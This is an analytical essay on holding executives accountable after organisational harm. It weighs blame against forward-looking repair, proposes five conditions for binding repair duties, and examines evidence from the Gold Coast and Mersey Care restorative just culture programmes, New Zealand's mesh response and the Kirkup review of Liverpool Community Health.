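Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, draw a related distinction between what a person is liable to, such as blame, punishment or paying compensation, and the grounds for making them liable. People arguing about leaders often confuse the two. Those who oppose punishing an executive may then seem to be excusing her from everything, and those who want her to pay for repairs may seem to want revenge.

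Compensation can be classed as backward-looking or forward-looking. Young treated it as mainly backward-looking, because it settles a debt from the past. In a restorative approach, it is part of repair, because the injured person still needs the money.

### The case for looking forward with leaders

Leaders are unusually well placed to fix problems. Sharpe relies on the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. The anaesthetist who picked up the wrong vial could warn his colleagues, but he probably could not change how the whole hospital bought and stored its drugs, as a chief executive could. Sharpe therefore wanted to extend the duty to help patients, or at least do no harm, to managers and administrators who never meet patients but have significant control over patients' welfare. She included hospital boards among those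 who should work on safety.

A sanction does not by itself fix what went wrong. If a hospital dismisses its chief executive, the nurses still work the same roster the next morning. Young argued similarly that for each sweatshop that closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere. Dismissal may even make repair harder by removing the person with the authority and knowledge to carry it out.

Repair can also begin before anyone has settled who deserves how much blame. When many people contributed to a decision, an inquiry may take years to work out what each of them knew, but the company can replace the faulty equipment in the meantime.

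Young also thought that blame makes powerful people defensive. Accused executives look for someone else to accuse, and they can usually find someone because others did contribute. Barry and Ferracioli reply that one person's liability does not reduce another's. If two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires join, both are liable for the damage. They add that the campaign against sweatshops succeeded partly because blaming large companies such as Nike gave ordinary customers a reason to act. Blame may therefore lead more people to put pressure on an executive, even if it makes her less cooperative.

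The usual argument for punishment is deterrence. After a ValuJet airliner caught fire in 1996 and 110 people died, the editor of *Aviation Week* supported prosecuting maintenance workers who had left safety caps off oxygen generators. He thought people needed some fear of prosecution for doing their jobs incorrectly. Dekker quoted this view to reject it, because he thought prosecution suppressed reports of errors rather than the errors themselves.

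Dekker's answer is strongest for slips, which nobody chooses to make. It is weaker for an executive who spends three weeks deciding whether to shorten a safety test, since she has time to consider what might happen to her. Deterrence still fails if she sees no danger, as Stockton Rush's dives in the Titan showed.

### Would fear make executives conceal more?

The evidence that punishment reduces reporting comes from people such as air traffic controllers and pilots, and Dekker cites no comparable evidence about executives. *Varieties of responsibility*, a paper about the duties of innovators, treats it as evident that blame for product failures makes people less willing to learn about defects. That is plausible, but it also matters how large the effect is and what else would make an executive keep quiet.

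In one respect the argument is stronger for executives than for nurses. Fear can lead a nurse to withhold her own report, but a frightened chief executive can hide what hundreds of other people have reported by narrowing an investigation, keeping its findings from the public and making secrecy a condition of every settlement.

An executive's control over her company's information weakens the case for offering her protection. If she could get immunity in return for disclosure, she could trade that information for leniency, and the more she had hidden, the more she would have to offer. An outside investigator can often do without her cooperation by demanding the documents and protecting the staff who speak.

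Even without the threat of personal blame, executives would have other reasons to conceal problems. Disclosure may bring lawsuits against the company, lower its share price and reduce the executive's bonus. A nurse who reports a near miss seldom has that much money at stake.

Sharpe's report includes a more encouraging case, the Veterans Affairs hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, which began telling patients about harmful errors they might never have discovered. Staff did this because they thought it was right, and after about a decade they found signs that it was saving the hospital money. This is only one hospital, but it shows that leaders can choose openness while their institution still faces claims.

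A sensible compromise is to lighten the sanction for an executive who promptly reveals a bad decision, and to treat hiding the decision as a separate and more serious offence. That keeps some of the incentive to speak up without promising her immunity.

### What can go wrong with a leader's promise to repair

If the executive who caused the harm also decides what counts as repair, she may choose a remedy that doesn't address her own decisions. The campaign against rule-breaking at Texas City was forward-looking, since managers wanted to prevent more accidents, but it put most of the burden on workers. Young noted a similar problem in the clothing industry, where employer-sponsored monitoring schemes that didn't meaningfully involve workers were often ineffective or harmful.

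Dekker's 2013 article offers little protection here, because he wrote that justice "can only be bargained". A pilot or a nurse may benefit from bargaining if the alternative is punishment from above. But when a chief executive negotiates with the families of people her company has injured, she has the lawyers, the documents and the money.

A leader who leaves before a repair is finished can also avoid responsibility for it. Suppose it takes five years to replace a refinery's pipework and the chief executive leaves after two. She can take credit for announcing the programme, and her successor can say that someone else made the promise. A leader can escape a sanction in the same way, since a company cannot dismiss someone who has already left. But a sanction can take effect in a day, whereas a serious repair may need years of attention from people who would rather spend the money on something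 else.

Some victims want someone to be blamed, and repair may feel to them like a way of avoiding that. Sharpe worried that talk of "the system" makes whoever caused the harm faceless and leaves the injured person powerless. She described how surgeons confess their errors to senior colleagues, who can then forgive them, without the patient present. An executive who apologises to her board and investors, but not to the people harmed, would be doing much the same.

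Victims want different things, though. Sharpe cites research showing that injured patients often brought claims for reasons other than money, such as wanting information and communication. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, discusses Jean Améry, who survived torture and saw the demand for punishment as a demand for recognition that someone had wronged him. Guljar thinks public inquiries can provide that recognition when a harm has no single perpetrator. Inquiries might satisfy some of the people an executive has harmed, especially if she has to explain herself to them in person. Others will still want her punished, and if investigators can identify her and show that she was reckless, telling victims that nobody in particular was responsible is not an adequate answer.

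The most damaging objection is that a duty nobody enforces may not change what anyone does. Barry and Ferracioli ask why people, including corporate executives, should act now if they know they will be absolved later under a purely forward-looking model. An executive would have weighty reasons each year to repair the harm, but her earlier failures would add nothing to those reasons. They also think this is unfair to others, because someone who wasted the means to help could pass more of the burden to those who had been careful. Goodin and Barry later made the same point about motivation in *Responsibility for Structural Injustice*, according to Gentile's *Structural injustice in contemporary political theory* (2024).

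In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that someone who has a duty and lets the time for it pass "is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility". Guljar replies that guilt tends to make people withdraw, and that organised public pressure can hold powerful people to account without it. He also supports sanctions, such as disqualifying executives who knowingly maintained harmful practices, as long as the purpose is to change an unjust system rather than to give people what they deserve.

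Anyone who gives this reply accepts most of the objection. Even if the sanction's purpose is forward-looking, nobody can disqualify an executive for *knowingly* maintaining a harmful practice without first finding out what she knew and did. Campaigners likewise have to know who has failed to act before they can put public pressure on them.

### Judging the failure to repair

Forward-looking accountability needs a backward-looking part. Someone has to check whether the executive did what she promised, and she has to face a consequence if she did not and has no good excuse. Legal scholars call blame for failing to respond properly after a harm "reactive fault."

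On this mixed view, a company could decide that the executive's budget cut was an understandable mistake and still penalise her for failing to reverse its effects. The company could also blame her for the original decision, since an offer to repair the damage should not excuse gross negligence.

The failure to repair is also much easier to judge fairly than most executive decisions. A written duty to repair avoids most of the problems that the culpability tools have with executives, because it specifies what the executive must do and by when, and it can prevent her from changing the terms. Hindsight biases reviewers less, because they can establish whether she met the deadline without knowing whether there has been another accident.

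She may still have an excuse if the board refused her the money or a supplier went bankrupt. But she would have to show that she warned someone in time and tried the alternatives.

### Five conditions for accountability that binds

None of these writers offers a test for telling a binding duty from an empty promise. Taken together, the objections suggest one with five conditions:

1. A named person owes a specified repair.
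2. There is a deadline and a public record of progress.
3. Someone outside that person's control checks the work.
4. Default has a consequence that the person cannot waive.
5. The people harmed have a say in what counts as repair.

A simple calculation shows why the first four depend on one another. Suppose that carrying out a repair would cost an executive $1 million in lost bonus, and that she would forfeit $3 million of deferred pay if someone found that she had failed to do it. If she considers only her own income, she will do the repair only when

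chance of losing the pay × $3 million > $1 million,

so the chance has to be more than one in three. If she writes the progress reports herself, it might be 10 per cent. Her expected loss from default is then $300,000, and it pays her to do nothing. With an outside inspector it might be 80 per cent, which makes the expected loss $2.4 million, and it pays her to do the repair. But if she can leave early and keep the money, or persuade a friendly board to return it, even a perfect inspector makes no difference. And if nobody has specified the repair or set a date, the inspector has nothing to check.

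Most executives also care about their reputations and the people they have harmed, so many would repair the harm anyway. The conditions are for executives who would not, and for those who intend to but might put it off because they are busy.

The fifth condition is there because an executive could satisfy the other four by promising something easy, such as a training course for junior staff, and completing it on time. The people harmed are more likely to notice that the promise doesn't address what went wrong.

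The chief executive of the hypothetical AI company whose model gave dangerous advice about medication might announce that the company takes full responsibility and will strengthen its testing. That announcement would meet none of the five conditions. A binding version would make her personally answerable for ensuring that within six months every model the company offers has passed tests on long conversations about health. The company would publish its progress, and an evaluator she had not chosen and could not dismiss would run the tests. She would lose deferred pay if she missed the deadline, unless an independent panel accepted her excuse. Injured users and bereaved families would help decide which kinds of advice the tests had to cover and what the company owed them for their losses.

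The conditions could still produce a scapegoat. If the company named its head of safety, who has no veto and no control over the launch date, it would be punishing her for something she could not do. The named person needs enough authority and budget to carry out the repair. When that person leaves, the duty should pass to their successor, but they should remain answerable for what they did in the post. Their deferred pay would have to stay at risk at least until an outsider had checked the work due during their tenure.

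It is also hard to decide how much say the people harmed should have. Some may want the company to withdraw the product, while others may depend on it. Few will know how to design a safety test, and some will want nothing more to do with the company. The ethicist Nancy Berlinger, whose work Sharpe summarises, suggested inviting injured patients to help hospitals improve, but warned against making them feel obliged to. A reasonable arrangement would let the people harmed propose repairs and object publicly to inadequate ones, while someone independent of the executive decides what she has to do.

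## How a restorative response works inside an organisation

Dekker coined the term "restorative just culture" in the 2010s, and the latest edition of his book on the subject is Dekker (2025), *Restorative Just Culture*. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter from an earlier edition, he compared the questions people ask under each approach:

| Retributive process | Restorative process |
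|---|---|
| Which rule did someone break? | Who has been hurt, or could have been? |
| Who broke it? | What do they need? |
| How bad was it, and what does the person deserve? | Whose obligation is it to meet that need? |
| Which manager or authority decides? | What part does the community play in learning from the event? |

A retributive review of the hospital technician who labelled blood tubes away from the bedside would establish that she knowingly broke a rule and then consider how serious that was. A restorative review would start with the patient who received the wrong blood and may need treatment, an explanation and some assurance that it won't happen to anyone else. The technician owes the patient a truthful account, but only the hospital can make bedside labelling easier.

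People, including executives, can therefore have obligations even if they broke no rule. Dekker also thought that an organisation could combine the two approaches.

### From harm to obligation

Dekker (2024), in *Restorative Just Culture Checklist*, turned the restorative questions into a short form. Its users consider four main groups, and can add others:

| Party | What it may need | What it should contribute |
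|---|---|---|
| First victims, such as patients or passengers | Information, restitution, reassurance about prevention | Their story, and a willingness to take part |
| Second victims, the staff involved in the incident | Psychological first aid, compassion, their job back | The truth, remorse, help with learning |
| The organisation | Information, leverage for change, a repaired reputation | Help for others, and a search for faults in the system |
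| The community that saw or felt the effects | Information and reassurance | A willingness to take part and to forgive |

*Humanising processes after harm part 2*, a study of patients and families, describes three kinds of need: substantive needs, about the harm itself; procedural needs, about how people communicate and make decisions about it; and psychological needs, about feeling acknowledged and respected. A company that sends an injured customer a cheque may meet the substantive needs and neglect the other two.

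The next part of Dekker's form is about forgiveness, which he describes as a gradual process of telling the truth, expressing remorse and rebuilding trust. He accepts that some victims will never forgive and that the parties may go separate ways. Finally, users check whether they have discussed the right thing to do, helped people heal emotionally, got the practitioner back to work and dealt with the wider causes.

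The form has no space for recording who agreed to do what, or by when. An organisation that uses it has to add one, or people may talk sincerely without making any enforceable promise.

### The Gold Coast evaluation

Mental health services, including Mersey Care in England, have been among the first to try the approach. Detailed before-and-after figures come from a service on Australia's Gold Coast, which covers a population of about 600,000. Turner, Sveticic and colleagues (2022), in *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion, second victim experiences*, describe its procedure:

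1. A clinician apologises to the patient or family, listens to them and answers their questions.
2. Trained volunteers among the staff offer support to colleagues involved in the incident.
3. The service's leaders meet weekly to decide which incidents need a formal review.
4. Reviewers ask the family about their concerns and what they would recommend.
5. The review team, which includes members of the clinical team, reconstructs the patient's care, including what went well.
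6. The team checks its findings, leaders respond with actions, and the service discusses the final report with the family.

The service tries to avoid root cause analysis, a common method of investigating accidents, because that method uses only reviewers from outside the treating team. Including the team makes sense when nurses know details that outsiders would miss. Including the people involved would be riskier in a review of a budget decision, because the executive who made the decision could help write the findings.

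Turner and colleagues compared recommendations from the two years before the change with those from the year after it. Auditors rated recommendations as weak if they relied on individual behaviour, as new rules and warnings do.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reviewed | 39 | 19 |
| Recommendations per incident | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Rated weak by auditors | 73% | 61% |
| Judged likely to make a difference | 65% | 81% |
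| Named one position responsible for follow-through | 97% | 99% |
| Included a plan to check that it was carried out | 65% | 96% |
| Included a plan to check whether it worked | 7% | 23% |

The service therefore became much better at planning to check whether people carried out the agreed actions, but it seldom planned to check whether those actions helped. Auditors rated only 8 per cent of the later recommendations as strong. Turner and colleagues reply that some "weak" measures, such as better teamwork, may suit a complex service well.

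Staff survey results also improved between 2017 and 2019. The share of staff who feared disciplinary action fell from 35 to 27 per cent, and the share who trusted the hospital to handle incidents fairly rose from 25 to 40 per cent. Most staff still lacked that trust, and only about half the workforce answered each survey.

The comparison has no control group. All 39 earlier reviews concerned incidents in the most serious category, which covers death and permanent harm, but only nine of the 19 later ones did. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect the different mix of cases. Most of the researchers worked for the service, and Dekker was also a co-author.

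The largest gap concerns families. Only 11 of the 19 reviews had a record of asking patients or carers for their views, and the service formally reported back in only eight. The evaluation did not measure what families thought of the process, so it is better evidence of how staff were treated than of whether the people harmed got what they needed.

Later reviews have added little evidence about restorative programmes. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 studies of health workers published between 2021 and July 2026. The Gold Coast programme was the only restorative programme they covered. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and none followed staff over time to see whether they reported more incidents. Increased reporting is the main reason for having a just culture.

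*Just culture in healthcare settings* (McKay, Innes and Hope, 2025) was more positive. It reviewed 23 studies and linked just culture programmes to more reporting and fewer adverse events. But it covered both ordinary and restorative just culture, and found that researchers defined and measured both inconsistently.

### Why leaders avoid it

Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024), in *Restorative Just Culture*, compared seven cases to find conditions that help or hinder a restorative response: five from the Dutch defence organisation, one from a Dutch hospital and one from a European airline. They identified eight conditions and grouped them into leadership qualities, fear of the media and the courts, and the involvement of second victims.

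The cases that went best concerned frontline work. A military pilot whose judgement was questioned apologised to his squadron, and his colleagues responded with understanding. At the hospital, parents whose baby had died after surgery were threatening to sue. The hospital offered them a conversation with a retired surgeon who had no connection to it, and the surgeon's plain explanation helped them accept that the baby could have died despite proper care.

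Three other cases concerned decisions by people in charge, and all left staff aggrieved. Aircrews complained for five years that sleeping in tents during exercises left them dangerously tired, until they faced threats to their careers if they persisted. A cargo worker objected six times to a badly packed dangerous load that his supervisor had told him to send, and then received 15 fines, which were later rescinded. Air traffic controllers wanted flights to stop while their radio system was failing, but traffic was only reduced. The controllers still resented senior managers after the fault was fixed, so removing a hazard doesn't necessarily restore trust.

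Seven cases cannot establish a pattern, especially as two of the researchers had observed or facilitated them. But their explanation is plausible. Leaders feel pressure to look decisive, and full disclosure might expose management's part in the incident. The researchers recommend moral courage, which is good advice but unlikely to help an executive who lacks it.

The airline relied on rules instead. It invites crews to watch a reconstruction of an unusual flight and explain what they were thinking. A written agreement prevents anyone from including the crew's comments in a report or starting a disciplinary process or safety investigation afterwards. This gives the airline information that only the crew has, so the case for making the same promise to a chief executive is weaker.

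### When an executive has the obligation

Dekker's checklist has no separate row for executives. A chief executive would probably speak for the organisation, which the form lists both as a party with obligations and as a harmed party that needs a better reputation. She could end up discussing the harm to the company with the people it had injured. The form's goals also include returning the practitioner to work, but whether an executive should keep her job may be the point in dispute. It would be better to list her by name and separate her obligations from the company's.

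New Zealand's response to harm from surgical mesh shows some of the other difficulties. The mesh, which surgeons use to support weakened tissue, has left some patients with life-changing injuries. In 2019 the health ministry commissioned a restorative programme that let patients tell their stories in writing, on video, at private meetings or in "Listening Circles" with other patients and representatives of the institutions involved. In *Humanising Government Inquiry*, Wailling, Middleton and colleagues (2026) studied the programme through interviews, documents and a survey of 215 patients and relatives, about half of those invited. Most patients felt that others in the circles treated them with dignity, and most officials and clinicians said that listening motivated them to act.

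Facilitators set rules about respectful listening and sharing time, but power was still unequal. Officials complained that some facilitators had become advocates for patients, and the facilitators replied that nobody could be both compassionate and neutral. In a later workshop, a participant describing her own experience of harm said she had chosen to write because she did not have enough power to be in the room. Injured people should therefore be able to take part fully without having to face the executive.

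Staff may need similar protection. A nurse is unlikely to say in front of her chief executive that the executive's budget cut led to a patient's death, particularly if she has seen colleagues punished for complaining. Someone outside the organisation could take her evidence separately. That person should also decide whom to invite, so that the executive can't leave out the people with the most damaging things to say.

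Legal advice can also weaken an executive's apology. According to *Humanizing harm*, a meaningful apology requires respectful dialogue, an acknowledgement of responsibility and action to meet people's needs. A company's lawyers may object to the acknowledgement because claimants could use it in court. The executive may then offer only sympathy and a promise to cooperate with investigators.

Injured patients in New Zealand generally cannot sue, so the country offers a partial test of whether lawsuits are the main obstacle. Participants in Wailling and colleagues' workshop nevertheless thought fear of coroners and the media discouraged people from expressing remorse. One pointed out that someone who admits a mistake in private cannot easily take a different position under cross-examination. By October 2026 there had still been no public apology. Protecting apologies from civil claims might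 help but probably would not be enough. An executive whose lawyers forbid an admission can still release documents, answer factual questions and pay for care.

Large numbers of victims make the process harder to run. The Listening Circles attracted 260 people instead of the expected 141, and 485 people used the written story database. One person who ran or supported the meetings said the first round had brought them closer to burnout than ever before.

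A company with a mass-market product could harm far more people. If 10,000 victims wanted to meet the chief executive in circles of ten, she would need about 19 years at one circle a week. Most would have to write instead, or rely on representatives they had chosen. Compensation and medical help should not depend on attending a circle, since the people most badly hurt may be the least able to attend.

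Being heard also doesn't guarantee action. Most of the mesh programme's recommendations have progressed or been carried out, but a change in political ideology halted planned legislation on medical products. Some patients still lacked the psychological care, compensation or surgery they needed. Workshop participants spoke of a "fallacy of system change", in which people identify problems and solutions but nobody acts on them.

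### Victims who ask for punishment

Mesh patients usually blamed doctors or manufacturers. They rarely accepted that "the system" was at fault, and they wanted someone to take responsibility. Most of the officials and clinicians thought the harm came from many factors outside their control. Some were also angry at having to answer for private hospitals, where most of the operations had taken place. The meetings helped people understand one another but did not settle this disagreement.

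The safety consultant Robert Long, a harsh critic of Dekker's approach, argues in *Is Restorative Justice a Panacea For Under Reporting?* that asking what is responsible, instead of who, lets executives avoid accountability. He compares it to investigating child abuse by priests and blaming only the church. He also thinks restorative meetings demand too much of victims, and cites research in which some said they forgave an offender simply to avoid embarrassment. He thinks few safety advisers have the skill to run such meetings.

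Long overstates the first point, because "whose obligation is it?" is also a question about who. But it is mainly about who should act next, and people can answer it without finding out who approved the dangerous decision. Dekker did advise organisations in 2013 to ask what was responsible for an accident rather than who, but that advice suits nurses better than executives.

The point about forgiveness is stronger. Dekker recognises that victims may refuse to forgive, but his form includes the heading "Ready to forgive?", and an injured person might reasonably feel pressure to say yes. An organisation could leave out that question and still find out what people need and who should provide it.

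Kathryn Turner, who led the Gold Coast evaluation, rejects the charge that the restorative process is lenient. She said in *Season four episode four*, a podcast from the Clinical Excellence Commission, an Australian health agency, that it involved more accountability than the traditional process. That may be true for a clinician who has to face a bereaved family, but it is less clear for an executive who can send a deputy or stop attending. Dekker warns in his checklist that the more powerful people are in an organisation, the fairer they find its retributive process. These people may come to prefer a restorative process when their own decisions are under review.

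If victims say they need punishment, a facilitator cannot provide it, but should not treat the request as a failure to heal. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues point out that a restorative process can run alongside a prosecution. Likewise, a company's board or a regulator could decide separately whether an executive deserves a sanction.

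## Mersey Care's programme and its treatment of managers

Mersey Care is an NHS trust, a public body that runs mental health and community services in and around Liverpool. In 2015 its leaders began to doubt how they disciplined staff, and from 2016 they introduced a restorative approach they call a "just and learning culture". They have been unusually frank about the harm their old procedures did, which makes the trust a good case for examining whether a restorative programme also applies to the executives who run it.

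### What the trust changed

Amanda Oates became executive director of workforce in January 2015. *Amanda Oates, Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust*, an interview from MiP, a trade union for health service managers, reports that about 4 per cent of staff faced disciplinary action each year and that more than half of the investigations ended with no case to answer. Many of those cleared had been suspended for long periods. Staff regularly lied in hearings, and Oates came to think they did so because they did not expect fair treatment.

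The chief executive, Joe Rafferty, learned of the problem from staff. The trust had set goals such as no suicides among its patients and no medication errors, and staff asked for a similar goal on blame. In the recorded talk *Transforming organisational culture principles and practice of restorative just culture*, Rafferty and Oates describe group work with about 400 senior staff. Half of the senior clinicians mentioned fear, blame, shame or dismissal when they described how it felt after something had gone wrong.

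Oates and the unions started with a pilot in one division, which aimed simply to reduce the number of investigations and suspensions. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture: a Study of the Practical and Economic Effects*, list what the trust changed over 18 months:

- Managers stopped suspending people unless there was evidence of a threat.
- Conversations among everyone affected by an incident replaced investigations of suspected offenders.
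- The trust removed judgemental language from its personnel policies and invited all staff to comment on them.
- Staff volunteered to be "ambassadors" for the programme at the trust's many sites.
- Reviews after serious incidents took place within 72 hours instead of five working days, with more counselling for the staff involved.

The conversations depended on the unions advising members to speak openly. The unions would not have done so if managers could have used the conversations in a later disciplinary case.

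The pilot began with a decision tree, but Oates and the unions soon replaced it with principles that gave personnel staff more freedom to judge each case. Staff, unions and managers still wanted some structure, so in 2019 the trust added a four-step framework meant to avoid formal investigations where possible. Oates's "killer question" is whether what someone did made sense to them in that situation on that day. This is local rationality again, which works better for starting a conversation than for deciding blame, and the trust mostly uses it that way.

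### The 2019 evaluation

Kaur and colleagues studied the trust just after the 18 months of changes. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two of its units fell 44 per cent, from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by 7 to 18 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017. Requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378, sickness absence fell, and fewer staff left.

The fall in cases is good evidence that managers did what the trust had asked, but weaker evidence that staff feel safer or patients get better care, because a freeze on suspensions reduces suspensions either way.

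Kaur and colleagues took the increase in reporting as a sign of trust, assuming that the real number of incidents had stayed about the same. However, the period includes at least a year before the pilot. Staff turnover had also been falling since early 2015, and Mersey Care was taking part in a national scheme to retain staff. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of these changes would have happened anyway.

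The researchers spent nine days at the trust with free access to its accounts and staff, but they interviewed nearly all managers or directors. The few exceptions included a union representative. The researchers acknowledged that interviewing frontline staff directly would have been valuable. The paper describes them as having no part in running the programme, yet two of its five authors were Rafferty and Oates, whose posts also appear in the list of interviewees. A third was Dekker, whose ideas the trust was applying.

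### Checking the £2.5 million

The best-known result is an estimated economic benefit of about £2.5 million a year. The estimate is based largely on the trust's salary costs, which Kaur and colleagues adjusted for inflation and for the organisations the trust had taken over. They also smoothed out a one-off charge in the total costs for 2016/17.

| £ million | 2014/15 | 2015/16 | 2016/17 | 2017/18 |
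|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary costs | 157 | 157 | 143 | 154 |
| Total operating costs | 212 | 220 | 218 | 216 |

Salary costs averaged £157 million a year before the programme and £148.5 million afterwards. Kaur and colleagues rounded the difference to £9 million, then converted it to "£4 million per year". This looks like a mistake, because the difference between two yearly averages is already a yearly figure. The mistake makes the estimated saving smaller. They added about £1 million for lower legal and termination costs, which brought the total to £5 million, and credited half of that to the programme. They called this split conservative, but it was an assumption with no data to support it.

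Nearly all of the fall in salary costs came in 2016/17, when they were £14 million below their earlier level. In 2017/18 they were only £3 million below it. If the programme was responsible, the saving should have grown as the programme spread from the pilot to the rest of the trust. Total operating costs did not fall, averaging £216 million before and £217 million after.

The savings that the researchers could link to particular effects of the programme were much smaller. They expected lower sickness absence to save £500,000 a year, but judging by the trust's sickness costs, it saved about £110,000. Spending on paid suspensions fell by about £50,000 a year. Together these savings make up 4 per cent of the £4 million. Legal costs fell by £270,000 and termination costs by about £700,000, which brings the total to £1.13 million. If half of that was due to the programme, it saved a little under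 £600,000 a year.

Later accounts left out the estimate's caveats. MiP's interview presented it as an annual saving that the trust was already making. Then Oates, in *Workforce Race Equality Standard (WRES)*, a case study for NHS England, put the saving from clinical suspensions and cover for absent staff alone at £1.7 million. The cost of cover may explain part of the gap between this and the £50,000 for paid suspensions, but the gap is very large.

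Sparing blameless people months of suspension would be worth doing even if it saved no money. But the expectation of saving 1 per cent of costs isn't a good reason for another organisation to adopt the approach.

### Figures since 2019

Later figures come mostly from the trust too. Oates reported that investigations had fallen by 54 per cent in two years while the workforce more than doubled. That implies the rate per employee fell by at least 77 per cent, close to the 80 per cent that MiP gives. However, the workforce grew largely through takeovers, and if the new staff came from services that held fewer investigations per employee, the rate would have fallen without any change in managers' behaviour. The case study was also meant to examine whether ethnic minority staff were more likely to face discipline than white staff, but the 54 per cent covers everyone, so it doesn't show whether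 that gap narrowed.

Rafferty (2024), in *Mersey Care's Journey to Restorative Just Culture*, claimed that the trust had avoided 1,972 investigations between 2016 and 2023. The figure depends on a guess about how many it would otherwise have held. His slides also compare incident reporting with that of neighbouring trusts, which is closer to the evidence the 2019 study lacked. But the comparison covers only the year to September 2022, and its heading describes a positive trend even though the note below describes steady reporting.

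NHS North West Leadership Academy's *Sustaining cultural improvement through change* reports that engagement in staff surveys rose gradually from 2021 to 2023, after the trust had grown from 3,000 staff to 11,000 in five years. Rafferty and Oates have said that incidents now do less harm. No independent evaluator appears to have compared these results with those of similar trusts, or asked injured patients and their families whether the programme helped them. In their talk, Rafferty and Oates said that extending the programme to people directly harmed was still in progress.

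### What the programme asked of managers

Oates has admitted that she did not know how her own procedures worked. "The higher you get up the tree, the more disconnected you can be," she told MiP, adding that she had not believed such things were happening in her organisation. Rafferty made a similar admission about blame. His slides include a question that other leaders may be asking themselves: "am I saying the old way I was harming people?" He has also described another healthcare organisation where staff gave much the same answers about blame, but the board decided that this was only a perception and carried on as before.

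Executives rarely make such admissions, and these probably helped staff to believe that the change was real. Oates was new to her post, so much of what she apologised for had been done by other people. But admitting distance is also fairly comfortable for an executive, because it presents them as badly informed and leaves open who wrote the policies, who let suspensions run for months, and why reports of the damage had not reached the top.

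The trust decided not to pursue those questions. "We're not reinvestigating the past; we have to draw a line," Oates told MiP, which called the decision difficult. NHS England's *Just and learning culture central to improving care* reports the trust's position that it cannot undo or reopen the past but can apologise when it gets something wrong. There are decent reasons for this, as old cases are hard to reconstruct and some people would not want to go through theirs again.

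But staff whom the trust had suspended and then cleared had the clearest claim in a restorative process. Some had mental health problems or stalled careers as a result. An apology may not be enough for someone who needs their record corrected or who lost a promotion. The decision not to reopen past cases also protected managers, including senior ones, from any finding about their part in those cases. The trust could have let people ask for a review of their own case without reopening every case.

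Oates changed line managers' assessments to put more weight on the wellbeing of their teams, and the trust began to include just culture among the skills it looks for when hiring and evaluating leaders. This makes managers answerable for how they treat people even when nothing has gone wrong. It is less clear whether the trust assessed its directors in the same way.

The 2019 study presents middle managers mainly as an obstacle. Kaur and colleagues did not investigate why, but thought it had to do with their complicated position between senior leaders and frontline staff. They interviewed few middle managers, so this explanation is rather weak. A manager who has to cover every shift, meet targets and stop using suspensions may resist because the job has become harder. If so, that is a reason to examine what the executives were asking for.

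No executive decision appears to have gone through the process. The trust's published accounts describe incidents with patients and complaints against staff, and neither a budget nor a takeover would normally start such a review. Oates and Rafferty discuss "organisational accountability" and say the old system often missed it. But they also follow Dekker in telling managers to ask "what" and "how" rather than "who". When a director made the decision, the organisation can then take responsibility without anyone in particular having to explain it.

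### The leaders of Liverpool Community Health

The review of a neighbouring trust, Liverpool Community Health, is an example of how executives can be examined. The trust ran district nursing, dentistry and other services from 2010 until Mersey Care took it over in 2018. Bill Kirkup, a doctor who had led an earlier inquiry into another NHS hospital, reviewed the trust's first four years at a national regulator's request. In *Report of the Liverpool Community Health Independent Review*, Kirkup (2018) found that patients had suffered unnecessary harm and that managers had bullied staff who objected.

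The causes were largely executive decisions. The board wanted the trust to become a foundation trust, a status that brings more independence, and thought it needed a cash surplus to qualify. Health services can generally save about 4 per cent a year at most, but the trust committed to saving 15 per cent in one year. It planned to cut the community dentistry budget by almost half, based on a comparison with high-street dentists, who treat different patients. The community dentists proposed a smaller saving of £1.5 million, but the trust went ahead with its original plan and suspended the clinical leaders who had questioned it.

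The trust was supposed to assess how each cut would affect patients, but its assessments were grossly deficient. At one point the finance director, who had set the savings targets, was responsible for clinical quality. For part of the period, the nurse director was also in charge of making the cuts. These arrangements made it less likely that anyone senior would object.

Staff who reported harm got little help. Senior managers discussed incidents at "scoping meetings", described in one account as an interrogation, and some staff felt physically sick beforehand. In its board papers, the trust responded to repeated failures by promising to "reinforce" the need for staff to do assessments or complete records, although there were too few staff to do them. Dentists took out the wrong tooth five times between 2012 and 2015, and the trust failed to report three of these errors at the time. Some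 dental staff kept informal notes of errors because they feared the consequences of using the official system. According to Oates, only one employee in four years had raised a concern about care with the trust's managers. Others went to the regulator or members of parliament.

Kirkup rejected the leaders' attempts to blame the system. The former chief executive, Bernie Cuthel, told him that governance had not been strong enough and that the unions had not come to her often enough. He agreed that governance was weak but pointed out that she was responsible for it. He identified the underlying cause as "the inexperience and unsuitability of the senior leadership", who could not see that they were out of their depth. He also criticised outside bodies for giving a new board little support and missing the warning signs.

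Kirkup acknowledged that middle managers were caught between a board that insisted on cuts and staff who could not work safely with those cuts, but he still called the managers' bullying inexcusable.

Hindsight probably affected some of his judgements, but the main ones don't depend on it. The board could have compared its own target with the 4 per cent guideline. In February 2013 directors heard in private of 26 serious pressure sores that year, and of the staff shortages that had contributed to some of the harm. The workforce plan they saw that month would remove the equivalent of more than 48 full-time district nursing posts over two years. Non-executive directors have a partial excuse, because executives sometimes played down risks before they reached the board, but the board still received enough information to prompt questions.

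The review could not force the leaders to answer its questions. It interviewed 63 people, but only two of the non-executives it invited responded, and it could not interview the nurse director or the director of human resources. The regulator had removed Cuthel after an inspection in late 2013. The chair and the other non-executives stayed until their terms ended, which made work harder for the new executives and, in Kirkup's view, sent staff mixed messages about who was responsible. Some middle managers accused of bullying moved to nearby trusts that were about to take over the services, so staff risked having to work for them again.

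Kirkup therefore recommended that the organisations taking on these staff urgently review past disciplinary and whistleblowing cases. Mersey Care was one of those organisations, and it had declined to do this for its own employees. It did look into the failed trust's past incidents, and leaders may find it easier to re-examine the past when somebody else was in charge. Its findings led the government to order a second investigation in 2019, which the official announcement, *Failings at Liverpool Community Health*, describes.

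Kirkup also asked the government to review how the NHS decides who is fit to be a director, which later contributed to proposals to bar some leaders from senior posts.

### The review of Mersey Care's own board

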